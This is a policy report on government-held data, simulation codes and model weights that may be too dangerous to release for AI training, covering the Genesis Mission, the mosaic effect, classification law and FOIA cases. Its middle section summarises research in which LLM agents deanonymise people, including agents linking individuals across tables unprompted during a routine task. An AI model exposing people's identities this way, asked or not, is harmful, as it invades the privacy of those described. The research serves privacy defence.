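# Which government-held models and datasets should never be released for AI training

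## What governments hold and what releasing it for training means

Governments hold records that nobody else has. Health services keep patient files going back decades, space agencies keep data from their telescopes and satellites, and weapons laboratories keep test results that no private company could lawfully produce. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want this material because AI systems learn from examples, and most developers have already used much the same data from the public internet. In the United States, the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025, is preparing a large share of the government's scientific data for AI training.

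Releasing most of those records would harm nobody, but a few could help someone build a weapon or disable a power grid, and others would expose patients' private lives. Telling them apart requires some understanding of what a model does with data and what "release" means, since people use the word for several different arrangements.

### What training does with data

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called model weights, often billions of them, and training is the process that sets those numbers. A training program feeds the model an example, say a sentence with its last word hidden, compares the model's guess with the true answer and computes an error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One step looks like this:

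w_new = w − η ∇L(w, x)

Here x is the example, L is the error, ∇L is the gradient (how fast the error changes as each weight changes) and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step over an enormous number of examples.

A dataset's influence spreads across the finished model's weights and mixes with the influence of all the other training data, so no one can later find the dataset and delete it as they would a file. The model mostly retains general patterns, but it can also store some passages closely enough for others to recover them, which researchers call memorisation.

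Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pretrain it on a huge, broad collection of data, which produces a general model. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset, at a small fraction of the cost. A dataset far too small to train a model from scratch can therefore still make an existing model much better at a narrow task, and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it.

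In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a plan to build scientific models and publish their weights, starting with Genesis-Science-1. It asked outside organisations for scientific data to use in pretraining, and for teams to fine-tune versions for particular fields. On the initiative's portal, the Department of Energy (2026) requests scientific text, code, documentation and structured technical collections for the early stages of training, and expert demonstrations, annotated tasks and tests for scoring the model's work for the later stages.

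### Datasets, codes and models

Datasets are the most familiar kind of government holding, and they vary widely. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists many, including veterans' electronic health records and genomes, more than 150 petabytes of NASA observations, environmental and clinical signals that might reveal a biological attack, and the measurements that let analysts trace nuclear material or bomb debris to its source. Some of these would be excellent for public science, but it seems very unlikely that a government would publish the nuclear forensics data.

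Simulation codes are programs that compute the behavior of a physical system, such as a reactor, a storm or a warhead. People tend to overlook them when discussing data, but anyone with a validated code can run it repeatedly and train a model on the output. Publishing a code can therefore amount to publishing every dataset it could produce. The Genesis order provides for synthetic data generated by the Department's computers. Old run logs and saved outputs contain some of the same knowledge as the codes.

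Governments also hold AI models that agencies have trained themselves or adapted from someone else's. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI will supply the Department of Energy with models that the Department can customise for its own data. The weights of a customised model reflect the data used to customise it, so an agency could keep a dataset secret and still release much of its value by publishing the model.

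### From open release to secrecy

Governments have several options between publishing a file and keeping it secret, and much of the disagreement about "opening" government data comes from treating these options as the same.

| Arrangement | Who can use the data or model | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, for any purpose, including training | No |
| Controlled access | Approved people, under conditions | Partly: the holder can close accounts, but copies already handed over depend on the recipient |
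| Secure research environment | Approved people, who bring their code to the data in a locked facility | Largely: only checked results have left |
| Full secrecy | Cleared staff who need it for their work | Yes, short of a leak or theft |

The Department of Energy already works at both ends of this range. In his talk *From Data Gravity to Discovery* (2026), Seth Berl, the Department's former deputy chief data officer, described internal, public and restricted tiers of access for science data, which the Department shares openly where possible. For weapons design and manufacturing, he said, access depends on security clearance and there is no public release.

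Unlike the other arrangements, open release is irreversible. An agency can remove a file from its website, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines or the models trained on them. The advantages that supporters claim for open weights depend on this permanence. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* argues that open weights let a laboratory run a model on its own machines, preserve one version for years and adapt it, without depending permanently on an outside supplier. Hostile users gain the same independence, so if a flaw comes to light a year after release, the publisher can put out a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

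An official who approves a release can judge it only against current models and methods, but the data will be available to every developer from then on, including those with far better tools. A government that wrongly withholds a dataset can release it a year later, having lost a year of research, but it can't take back a dataset it has released.

Irreversible releases are not necessarily bad. Ordinary scientific publication is irreversible too, and almost all of it is worth having. But irreversibility makes it worse to release something that should have been withheld, so it matters most where the possible harm is large and hard to bound.

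### The legal labels

US law sorts government information into categories that partly settle how an agency may handle it.

- **Public information** is whatever the government has released, or may release without restriction.
- **Controlled unclassified information** is not secret in the formal sense, but federal rules require holders to safeguard it or limit its spread.
- **Classified information** is information that officials, acting under an executive order, have judged would damage national security if disclosed; the levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.
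- **Restricted Data** is information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects under a separate system of its own.

Controlled unclassified information is the category outsiders are least likely to know, but scientists often encounter it. Georgia Tech's *FAQs — Academic Research Security Compliance and Risk Mitigation* contrasts it with fundamental research, whose results researchers ordinarily publish. The controlled category includes export-controlled technical data, such as the blueprints and instructions needed to make military equipment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, says a Department of Energy order requires staff to review every document for controlled information before public release, and to remove or decontrol whatever they find.

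These labels apply to information in its current form and show what the law forbids. A reviewer who finds no label knows only that no law forbids release, not whether a model trained on the material would gain a dangerous skill. The categories were created long before that was a concern.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), to expand the use of federal data in AI. The order describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of using them to train scientific models and to build AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks with some independence. The department is to do this through the American Science and Security Platform, which joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, data, models and automated experiments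 into one system.

Section 3 of the order calls for "secure access to appropriate datasets", both open and proprietary, subject to classification, privacy and intellectual-property protections, but the order does not require their publication. The section gave the Secretary of Energy 120 days, until late March 2026, to identify the first data and models for the platform and to plan how to bring in more from other agencies, universities and companies, with cybersecurity measures in proportion to the risk. Under section 5, the Secretary must set "uniform and stringent" rules on classification, privacy and export control for outside collaborators who use the data, and must hold user vetting to the highest standards.

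These constraints are real, but nearly all of them refer to laws that predate the order. The order adds no test of its own for which datasets are too dangerous to share. It does not address what harmless datasets might reveal when the platform combines them, or what a model might learn to do from them. Section 3 relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which the order does not define.

The programme has since grown quickly. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the participation of more than 15 agencies, including the health, defence, veterans', agriculture and interior departments. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the programme has 33 official research challenges, up from 26, and that its first funding round gave 342 organisations, including universities, private companies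 and federal laboratories, access to a shared platform called the American Science Cloud. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that industry has pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support.

Access for 342 approved organisations is still controlled access, though on a generous scale. The open-weights initiative goes further because anyone will be able to download the finished weights of Genesis-Science-1, which may be trained on material from the national laboratories, including experimental data, simulation outputs and the run logs of supercomputing campaigns.

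Much of the sorting remains to be done. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson in November 2026 that making existing datasets ready for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort". Someone has to look at each collection to clean and describe it, so considering at the same time whether to release it would take little extra work.

### How the datasets are screened

The published rules leave most decisions about release to the institutions that hold the data. The Department of Energy's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing*, guidance for Genesis research teams, encourages them to share as much as possible openly. It also tells them to put everything through their own institution's export control, security and public release reviews before it leaves the collaboration. Genesis "is developing" mission-wide mechanisms for deciding how to share data. Oak Ridge National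 Laboratory's computing centre, the OLCF, likewise makes project leaders responsible for knowing whether they hold sensitive material, though its *ECCN Numbers* flatly bars classified and weapons-design information from the centre's machines.

The most concrete tool so far is the data card, a structured description that accompanies a dataset. Diana McSpadden, a data steward at the Jefferson Lab in Virginia, set out its contents in *ModCon Metadata and Datacards* in June 2026. A complete card must state the dataset's export-control and privacy status, whether its owners permit training on it, and any safety considerations. It can also name the models that developers have trained on the data, so that an agency that finds a problem later could at least trace where the data went. Data cards are useful, but they record decisions that somebody has already made and offer no method for making them.

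The Department of Energy puts contributions to Genesis-Science-1 through five gates. The first four cover whether the material suits the science, what rights and handling terms apply, whether experts and tests are in place to support it, and whether the developers can integrate it. The fifth is the final selection. The rights and handling gate comes closest to a security check, but no gate is dedicated to dangerous capability or to what a contribution might reveal in combination with others. The timetable was also short. Applications for the first batch of pretraining data closed on 14 August 2026, and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August. Arcee AI, which is building the model, promises in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that laboratory material will also have to pass the Department's own release review before it enters. That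 review may well go beyond the legal labels, but the announcement does not describe its criteria.

The people running the programme know about at least part of the gap. Dana Grisham, who co-leads the Genesis data team, told a Department conference that each data domain will keep control over access to its own holdings, and listed "mosaic effects, data aggregation" among the major challenges the team must still tackle (Grisham, 2026). The mosaic effect occurs when records that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive together. Local control is poorly suited to catching it, because the steward of one collection has no particular reason to know what is in the others.

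### Never release, or never use

Data that is too dangerous to publish can still be suitable for AI training. Weapons data is the clearest case. In Berl's comparison, it never goes to the public, but sharing it between the weapons laboratories is a key priority. The White House expansion includes projects to apply AI to nuclear weapon components and nuclear forensics, using data that no one proposes to post online. Similarly, the Department of Veterans Affairs can train a model on veterans' health records to catch disease earlier without releasing the records to the public.

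Many records need protection only for a while, until a patch is in place or a negotiation ends, so delaying their release is enough. This report covers the datasets, simulation codes and model weights that a government should never put where anyone can download, copy and train on them, even if its own scientists, or vetted outsiders working under supervision, continue to use them.

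## How harmless records reveal secrets when combined

Reviewers usually check each dataset on its own, which is enough to catch a secret in a single record but not the mosaic effect, in which harmless records reveal a secret when combined. The term comes from intelligence work, according to E Pluribus Unum's *Open government experts raise concerns about “mosaic effect” in open data policy* (2013). It covers at least four different processes, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

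### Linkage, accumulation, trends and gaps

The most familiar process is linkage, which means joining records about the same person, place or shipment to learn something that neither record contained. In Nextgov's *The mosaic effect and big data* (2014), Marion Royal, who directed the federal data catalogue Data.gov, said someone could join transport data to energy production data and work out where trains and trucks were moving oil and gas. Linkage requires a detail that both records share, such as a place or a date, so an agency can often prevent it by deleting that detail or making it less precise.

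In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, warned that production, processing and shipping records that each covered a trivial amount of material would, if enough were combined, disclose a total that deserved protection. The chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information* quotes the warning and the Commission's remedy, which was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

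Withholding a few records does little to stop someone from learning a secret by combining the rest. If a plant made 250 shipments of 40 kilograms in a year, an outsider who saw only 240 of them would estimate the total at 9.6 tonnes, 4 per cent below the true figure. There is also no natural point at which a growing list becomes sensitive. The same chapter cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, but nobody can say whether the locations of 23 or 498 should be.

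Titles and dates can reveal the direction of a research programme even if every title is bland. For several years, the US Department of Defense published indexes of the unclassified titles of its technical reports. It then began to classify the indexes because officials believed they revealed trends in defence research, and the dispute ended up in court. If an index lists nine reports on one heat-resistant alloy this year and none last year, for example, a reader can tell that something has changed without opening any of the reports.

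Gaps in published research can also reveal secrets. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin about the strange silence on nuclear fission research in the United States, Britain and Germany, and urged him to build a uranium bomb. The secrecy that protected the results had also drawn attention to the project.

Blurring secret sites on a map can reveal where they are. The Russian service Yandex Maps blurred military sites in Israel and Turkey, almost certainly because those governments asked it to. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, searched the map for blurry patches and listed more than 300 airfields, bunkers, bases and other sites, as *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* recounts. The analyst had earlier located four Israeli missile batteries from radar interference,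 and the blurring confirmed all four. US companies followed a 1997 law that kept their imagery of all of Israel at a resolution no better than about two metres, so no site stood out. An agency that removes one site from an otherwise complete file risks revealing it, so it would usually do better to withhold a whole category or coarsen everything equally.

### The arithmetic of linkage

Linkage is the easiest of these processes to calculate. Suppose an agency with 2,000,000 employees publishes a pay file without names. Each row gives a home postcode, a month and year of birth, a job code and a salary. Someone looking for one employee already knows the first three details, perhaps from a social media profile.

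| Detail | Share of employees with the same value | Candidates from this detail alone | Candidates left after adding it to the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Birth month and year | 1 in 500 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Job code | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The last figure is the expected number of chance matches, meaning other employees who happen to fit all three details. For N people and details with shares p₁ to pₖ, the formula is

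E = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and here it gives 2,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 0.02. If the employee is in the file, there is about a 98 per cent chance that theirs is the only matching row, and whoever finds the row also learns the salary. A reviewer who considered the details one at a time would have seen at least 1,000 candidates for each and passed all three. (If the employee is not in the file, any match is a coincidence and the searcher has the wrong person.)

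The multiplication is valid only if the details are independent, and real ones often aren't. Suppose the postcode is next to a shipyard, and half of the postcode's 1,000 employees hold the shipyard's job code. The job code then removes only half of the remaining candidates, instead of the 99 in 100 used in the formula. The expected number of matches is 1,000 × 1/500 × 1/2 = 1, fifty times the naive figure, so the employee is much harder to pick out.

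Correlation can also make an employee easier to identify. If only one person in the postcode holds a certain job code, those two details identify that person without a birth date, even though the formula predicts ten candidates. At each step, the correct calculation uses the share of people with the new detail among those who already match the earlier details. An agency can also count the actual combinations in its own file, but not combinations with details that another body publishes later.

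A few ordinary facts, when combined, can identify most people in a population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87 per cent of the US population. It also cites a study of mobile phone records in which four time-stamped locations were enough to identify 95 per cent of the people.

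### The Data.gov warning

The US government ran into the mosaic effect when it began putting its datasets in one place. Data.gov opened in May 2009 with 47 datasets, and Royal recalled that nobody had considered the problem then. About six months later, according to Royal's account in Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014), the security agencies warned the site's staff that people might combine datasets to learn things no single one recorded. For example, someone might work out how often trucks moved between agency locations.

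Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) that the National Security Council gave input whenever the office released sensitive data, such as a dataset from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the 2013 federal open data policy told agencies to consider the mosaic effect, open-government groups worried that agencies would withhold too much. E Pluribus Unum reported that scholars and journalists had long suspected officials of using mosaic arguments to refuse freedom-of-information requests.

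By 2014 the catalogue held more than 90,000 datasets, and Royal could recall only one occasion when staff had asked an agency to recheck what it had posted. This is only partly reassuring, because staff could not count the problems they had missed. David McClure, who worked on open data at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, told the same conference that most agencies had checked their own data for personal identifiers and then posted it, without really knowing how others might combine it. On managing the unrecognised threats, he said, "I don't know how to."

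After the September 11 attacks, RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* examined 629 federal datasets of maps and locations from an attacker's point of view. Less than 1 per cent appeared both useful and unique, and agencies had already stopped publishing those. The study found no dataset that an attacker would need, so withholding maps wholesale would mostly protect nothing. But the percentage counts datasets one at a time, and the study was done well before a machine could search and join thousands of files for a few dollars.

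### Agents that search for a user

Combining records used to take skill and patience. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had to design an algorithm to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. A user can now give a language model an anonymous record and a search tool and ask it to identify the person described. The model picks out distinctive details, runs searches, reads the results and checks the candidates. It can do this even with records that were not in its training data.

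Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. They drew pools of 1,000 users from the original dataset and gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, after shifting the dates by up to three weeks and changing about half of the scores by a star. From two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right user 79.2 per cent of the time, against 56.0 per cent for the purpose-built method (60.2 per cent at a looser setting). An agent running Claude 4.5 did so 53.3 per cent of the time. From eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. Probably more important, the agents needed only plain-language instructions, whereas the original attack had needed experts.

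Lermen and colleagues tested whether people could be identified from ordinary prose. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details from their profiles, and asked an agent to find each person on the web. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. In a larger test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the system was set cautiously enough that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

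The linkage formula helps explain these results. A larger pool means more chance matches, but prose contains so many details that the product of their shares can stay very small. With 90 per cent of guesses correct, the system found 68.3 per cent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Matching was much easier when there were more shared details. When the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them, they succeeded for 3.1 per cent of users with one film in common and 48.1 per cent of users with ten or more. Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link their own accounts in public are probably easier to find than people who want to hide.

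The closest parallel to a government release is a set of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used off-the-shelf tools to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues matched 9 of 33 scientists to names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The first two rates were higher at least partly because the researchers had selected scientists who talked about particular projects. None of the three teams could check its matches against the true names.

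To check the models' answers reliably, Wen and Li then generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 model configurations, and the best five identified 47 to 48 per cent. Removing names and other obvious identifiers with standard software helped little, since a description of someone's role, a project and the years it took can identify a person about as well as a name. After this removal was applied to 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified, at least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of them.

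The searches failed mainly when they did not find the person at all. Once the person appeared in a search result, the models identified them in 91.2 per cent of cases, but even the best configuration found the person for only 53.3 per cent of the interviews. Government releases can add the named public records that failed searches lack. A staff directory or a list of grants may contain nothing sensitive and still help identify people in somebody else's anonymous dataset.

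Agents can also link records when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten records each, with one person in common, and asked a routine business question. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to nearly zero, but the agents then did somewhat worse at the task. An ordinary analyst may therefore expose a secret this way without looking for it.

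None of these experiments used government records, and the re-identification tests all concern people. People are an easier case for an agent because it can usually check its guess against a public profile. Someone inferring the size of a stockpile from delivery records has no such profile to check. The experiments also do not measure how well agents add up quantities, read trends from titles or notice gaps, and Ko and colleagues say that their cases cannot establish how often linkage happens in practice. The same tools seem likely to work on a federal catalogue, since they routinely join tables and read thousands of titles, but a success rate from the interview studies can't be assumed to hold for Data.gov.

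### Combination inside a trained model

A model can also combine facts it absorbed in training, without running a search. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes this from answering from documents the model can consult, and gives the example of an organisation that keeps fine-tuning a model on its internal files. The distinction matters for oversight because an agency can log the searches an agent makes on its systems, but has no comparable log of the facts a model has combined in its weights.

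*Connecting the Dots* (2024) first showed clearly that a model can infer a fact that none of its training documents states. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every document that stated it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance between a known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none of the statements identified the place. When the researchers asked for the name of the city, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

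The researchers also trained models on the results of individual coin flips. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models from the probabilities the models gave in their answers. The training process had accumulated information in the way that the Atomic Energy Commission worried about.

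In both tests, the researchers built narrow datasets in which every example pointed to the hidden fact. Real archives are far messier. The models did badly on more complex hidden structures, and the researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could infer hidden facts in situations that matter for safety. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding, reporting that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. A published document could therefore supply one part of a secret and a later fine-tuning set the other.

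Combining two separate facts is harder for models than pooling many examples of a single fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on invented facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and on some examples that combined them. The model could make a new combination if its training had included the second fact as the second step of another combination. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model performed near chance, even though it had learned both facts. The lower layers worked out B, but the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that was already there. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share the same weights, the model combined facts much more reliably, so this weakness may not last.

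*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Each prompt contained the facts, which were three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, along with a question. Without written reasoning, no model reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time. The result may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are probably much bigger.

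These results offer little reassurance because the tests require the model to answer at once, while current models normally write out intermediate steps. A model that has stored two records can recall the first, write down what it implies, and then recall the second. Whether the secret stays protected then depends on whether the model remembers the records.

Models evidently retain a good deal of information about people. Wen and Li switched off web search for three models with openly published weights, and the models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the synthetic interviews. In these cases a model linked a new anonymous record to something it had learned in training, so its memory served as the second dataset. For the two strongest models, Wen and Li estimate that blocking every search result would still leave about half of the successful identifications. An agency that strips names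 from a file therefore has to allow for what such models have already learned about the people in it. Anyone can run these models privately, where no company can refuse a request to identify someone.

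## How the law treats compilations of unclassified information

US officials and judges argued about the mosaic effect decades before anyone trained a language model. The disputes usually began when an agency refused a request for a collection of records, although no single record in it was secret. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law, lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including datasets. An agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions, and the national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. To withhold a revealing collection of harmless records, an agency therefore often needs to show that it can classify the collection.

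### The rule in force

The current rule is section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that none of them reveals alone. That association must also meet the order's general standards for secrecy:

- An official with original classification authority, which is the power to declare something secret for the first time, makes the decision.
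- The government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons, intelligence sources, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific matters relating to national security.
- The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. Basic research with no clear link to national security cannot be classified.

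Size alone is therefore no reason to classify a collection. In the missile silo puzzle, one location is unclassified and the full list of 500 is classified. An official could classify the full list because it reveals something that no single location does, that there are no other silos to find. It is hard to name anything that a list of 23 reveals beyond the locations themselves. A list of 499 is almost as useful to an attacker as the full list, but it does not show that only one silo is missing unless the reader already knows the total. Section 1.7(e) sets no threshold, so two careful officials could easily disagree about a list of 200.

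The order still appears to be in force in December 2026. In mid-2026 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press listed what the Pentagon could already classify under the order, in *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*. In September, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders still governed almost all classification. The main exception is Restricted Data.

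The directive that implements the order, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), makes classifying a compilation a derivative decision, in which someone applies guidance that an original authority has already written. If the compilation reveals something the guidance does not cover, that person must refer it to an original authority. Harper gives the last government-wide figures, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The system is thus fairly well suited to catching combinations that somebody anticipated. Catching the rest depends on a clerk or data steward noticing that two files that seem harmless separately reveal something sensitive together.

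Agencies also need to apply this rule before release. To reclassify information that the government has properly declassified and released, an agency head must personally approve the decision document by document, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing attention to it. The Information Security Oversight Office interprets this to mean the agency can identify and contact most of the holders. For material on the internet, officials have to consider how often people have opened it and whether they have copied it, and a popular training set would fail that test within days of release.

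### Quist's rule and the keystone principle

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, wrote the most careful treatment of the problem, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, for the Department of Energy in 1991. He defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials from many sources in one document, and he distinguishes compilations by what the compiler contributes. A clerk who lists road distances between cities from public maps adds nothing to the information in them. The editors of the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* use expert judgement to pick out reliable values, which gives readers information that was not in the scattered sources. Quist calls this contribution "substantive value".

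His argument starts from the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that officials must not divide a secret in such a way that every piece, including its context, is unclassified. If a secret S consists of pieces p₁ to pₙ, the principle and its logical equivalent are:

S is classified → at least one of p₁ … pₙ is classified

none of p₁ … pₙ is classified → S is not classified

Quist derives his own rule from the second line. Under this rule, officials should leave a compilation unclassified if all its components are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

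The derivation is valid, but the keystone principle is an instruction to officials, who can break it by mistake. When they do, a pile of unclassified documents contains a secret. Quist accepts this, but he attributes it to an earlier error and says the remedy is to classify one or more of the pieces. Classifying the compilation itself would not help, he argues, because an adversary can collect the same pieces and make its own. The government would take on the burdens of secrecy without keeping anything secret, and people would take its other secrets less seriously. He cites a Pentagon committee that in 1956 described classifying such compilations as an attempt "to do the impossible".

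On this reasoning, the premises of the silo puzzle conflict. If the full list needs protection, some of the locations need protection too. If one piece of a jigsaw showed the face, an agency could withhold just that piece. But silo locations are interchangeable, like shipment records, so the agency would have to withhold most of them to protect the force. Either the list was never worth protecting, or it was a mistake to declare even one location unclassified.

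It is hard to foresee which combinations will be revealing. Quist tells officials to assume that anyone who receives an item is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related public information. Few such readers existed when he gave this advice in 1991, but an AI agent with a search tool now comes fairly close. That makes his advice more apt today, and much harder to follow. A catalogue of 90,000 datasets, about the size of Data.gov in 2014, contains about 4 billion pairs, and many of the revealing combinations involve more than two datasets.

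Unlike Quist's rule, the executive order allows for human error. Under section 1.7(e), an official who discovers a dangerous combination late can still classify the compilation, even though its pieces are in circulation. This offers some protection if the pieces are slow or difficult to collect, but very little if collecting them is easy.

Quist considered whether the labour of making a compilation could justify classifying it. Officials sometimes classify scientific data that a rival could obtain by routine methods, solely to make the rival spend its own time and money. During the Manhattan Project the guideline was about 15 person-years of effort. One could argue that a compilation that took as much work deserves the same treatment, even if the work was purely clerical. Quist rejected the idea because producing scientific data takes expertise and compiling a list does not. He also drew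 on copyright law, where most US appeals courts held that labour alone did not earn a compilation protection, and on trade secret law, where effort spent arranging public facts did not make them a secret. These analogies are not very strong, since copyright is meant to reward authors, while secrecy is meant to deny help to enemies, who save the same effort whether a physicist or a clerk did the work.

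### Why the damage does not add up

Quist also argued from arithmetic. Officials classify an item only if disclosing it would cause damage, so an unclassified item causes zero damage, and any number of zeros still makes zero. This is his weakest argument. In the mosaic effect, two items together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone:

D(A and B) > D(A) + D(B)

In the pay-file example, no single detail identified the employee, but three together did. An item may also be unclassified only because the damage from releasing it is too small to count, and small amounts of damage can add up.

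He did use amounts other than zero for items that are already classified. If disclosing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000, then disclosing 100 different Confidential items would do as much damage as disclosing one Secret item, so the collection should be Secret. The items must really be different, since disclosing a hundred access codes for one computer does little more harm than disclosing one.

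The scale fails when people share documents. Quist imagines one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50. Each has fewer than 100, so each is Confidential, and an agency can give either to an employee with the lower clearance. An employee who receives both has 110 items and, under the rule, holds Secret information without the clearance for it, even though both reports are marked correctly and nobody broke a rule by handing them over. Whether the information is Secret now depends on what one person has read, which no label on a document can record. Someone who read two new Confidential items a week would pass 100 within a year. Quist thought the rule was sound in theory but recommended that the Department not adopt it.

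The same thing happens with the silos. Suppose disclosing all 500 locations does 100 units of damage and each location contributes equally, at 0.2 units.

| Locations on the list | Damage | Level on Quist's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Unclassified |
| 4 | 0.8 | Unclassified |
| 23 | 4.6 | Confidential |
| 499 | 99.8 | Confidential |
| 500 | 100 | Secret |

The threshold determines whether any given list is classified, but it does not protect the locations. A group of 125 people could each request four locations, receive them as unclassified information, and pool the results. The assumption that each location adds an equal share of the damage is also doubtful, because the last location probably helps an attacker more than the first. But no choice of numbers would prevent pooling, because the threshold applies to each request and the damage depends on all the locations combined.

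### Four court cases

Courts have addressed the pooling of unclassified information. Quist recounts four FOIA cases in which the agencies did better than one would expect from his rule.

In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a federal district court ordered the Pentagon to release every unclassified entry in the indexes of report titles that it had begun to classify. Every title was unclassified on its own, so the Pentagon released the complete indexes. The court never decided whether the compilation itself had been properly classified.

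In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Halperin asked for the number and exact titles of two series of council memoranda issued since January 1969. The council refused, even after he narrowed the request to the unclassified titles. Its staff secretary argued that the titles, taken together, would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court upheld the refusal but left Halperin free to seek any list with the titles in "scrambled" order. Quist treats the dates and sequence as information the compiler had added, so the result is consistent with his rule.

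In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for four readiness ratings for each of 168 major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The district judge ordered release, partly because 168 people could get the same result by asking for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and stopped it. The appeals court reversed the decision, deferring to the Army's reading of its own regulation, relying on statements from three generals, and accepting that the compilation contained an "added factor" of sensitivity.

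Quist says that *Taylor* doesn't contradict him, because an added factor counts as substantive value. This reading is strained, as he partly concedes. The sensitive fact was the Army's overall combat potential, which anyone could deduce from the ratings, so the compiler had added nothing. The Army's actions support him better. Immediately after refusing the reporter's request, it changed the regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle requires.

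*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) was another case about the Pentagon's report titles. The appeals court accepted that a compilation of unclassified entries could be secret, but it set aside the judgment in the Pentagon's favor and told the district court to establish several facts, such as whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue that anyone could read in a public library. By then the Pentagon had replaced the publication with one that left out some details. The plaintiff argued that this proved the Pentagon could have separated the harmless parts of the old issues too, but the district court denied the request.

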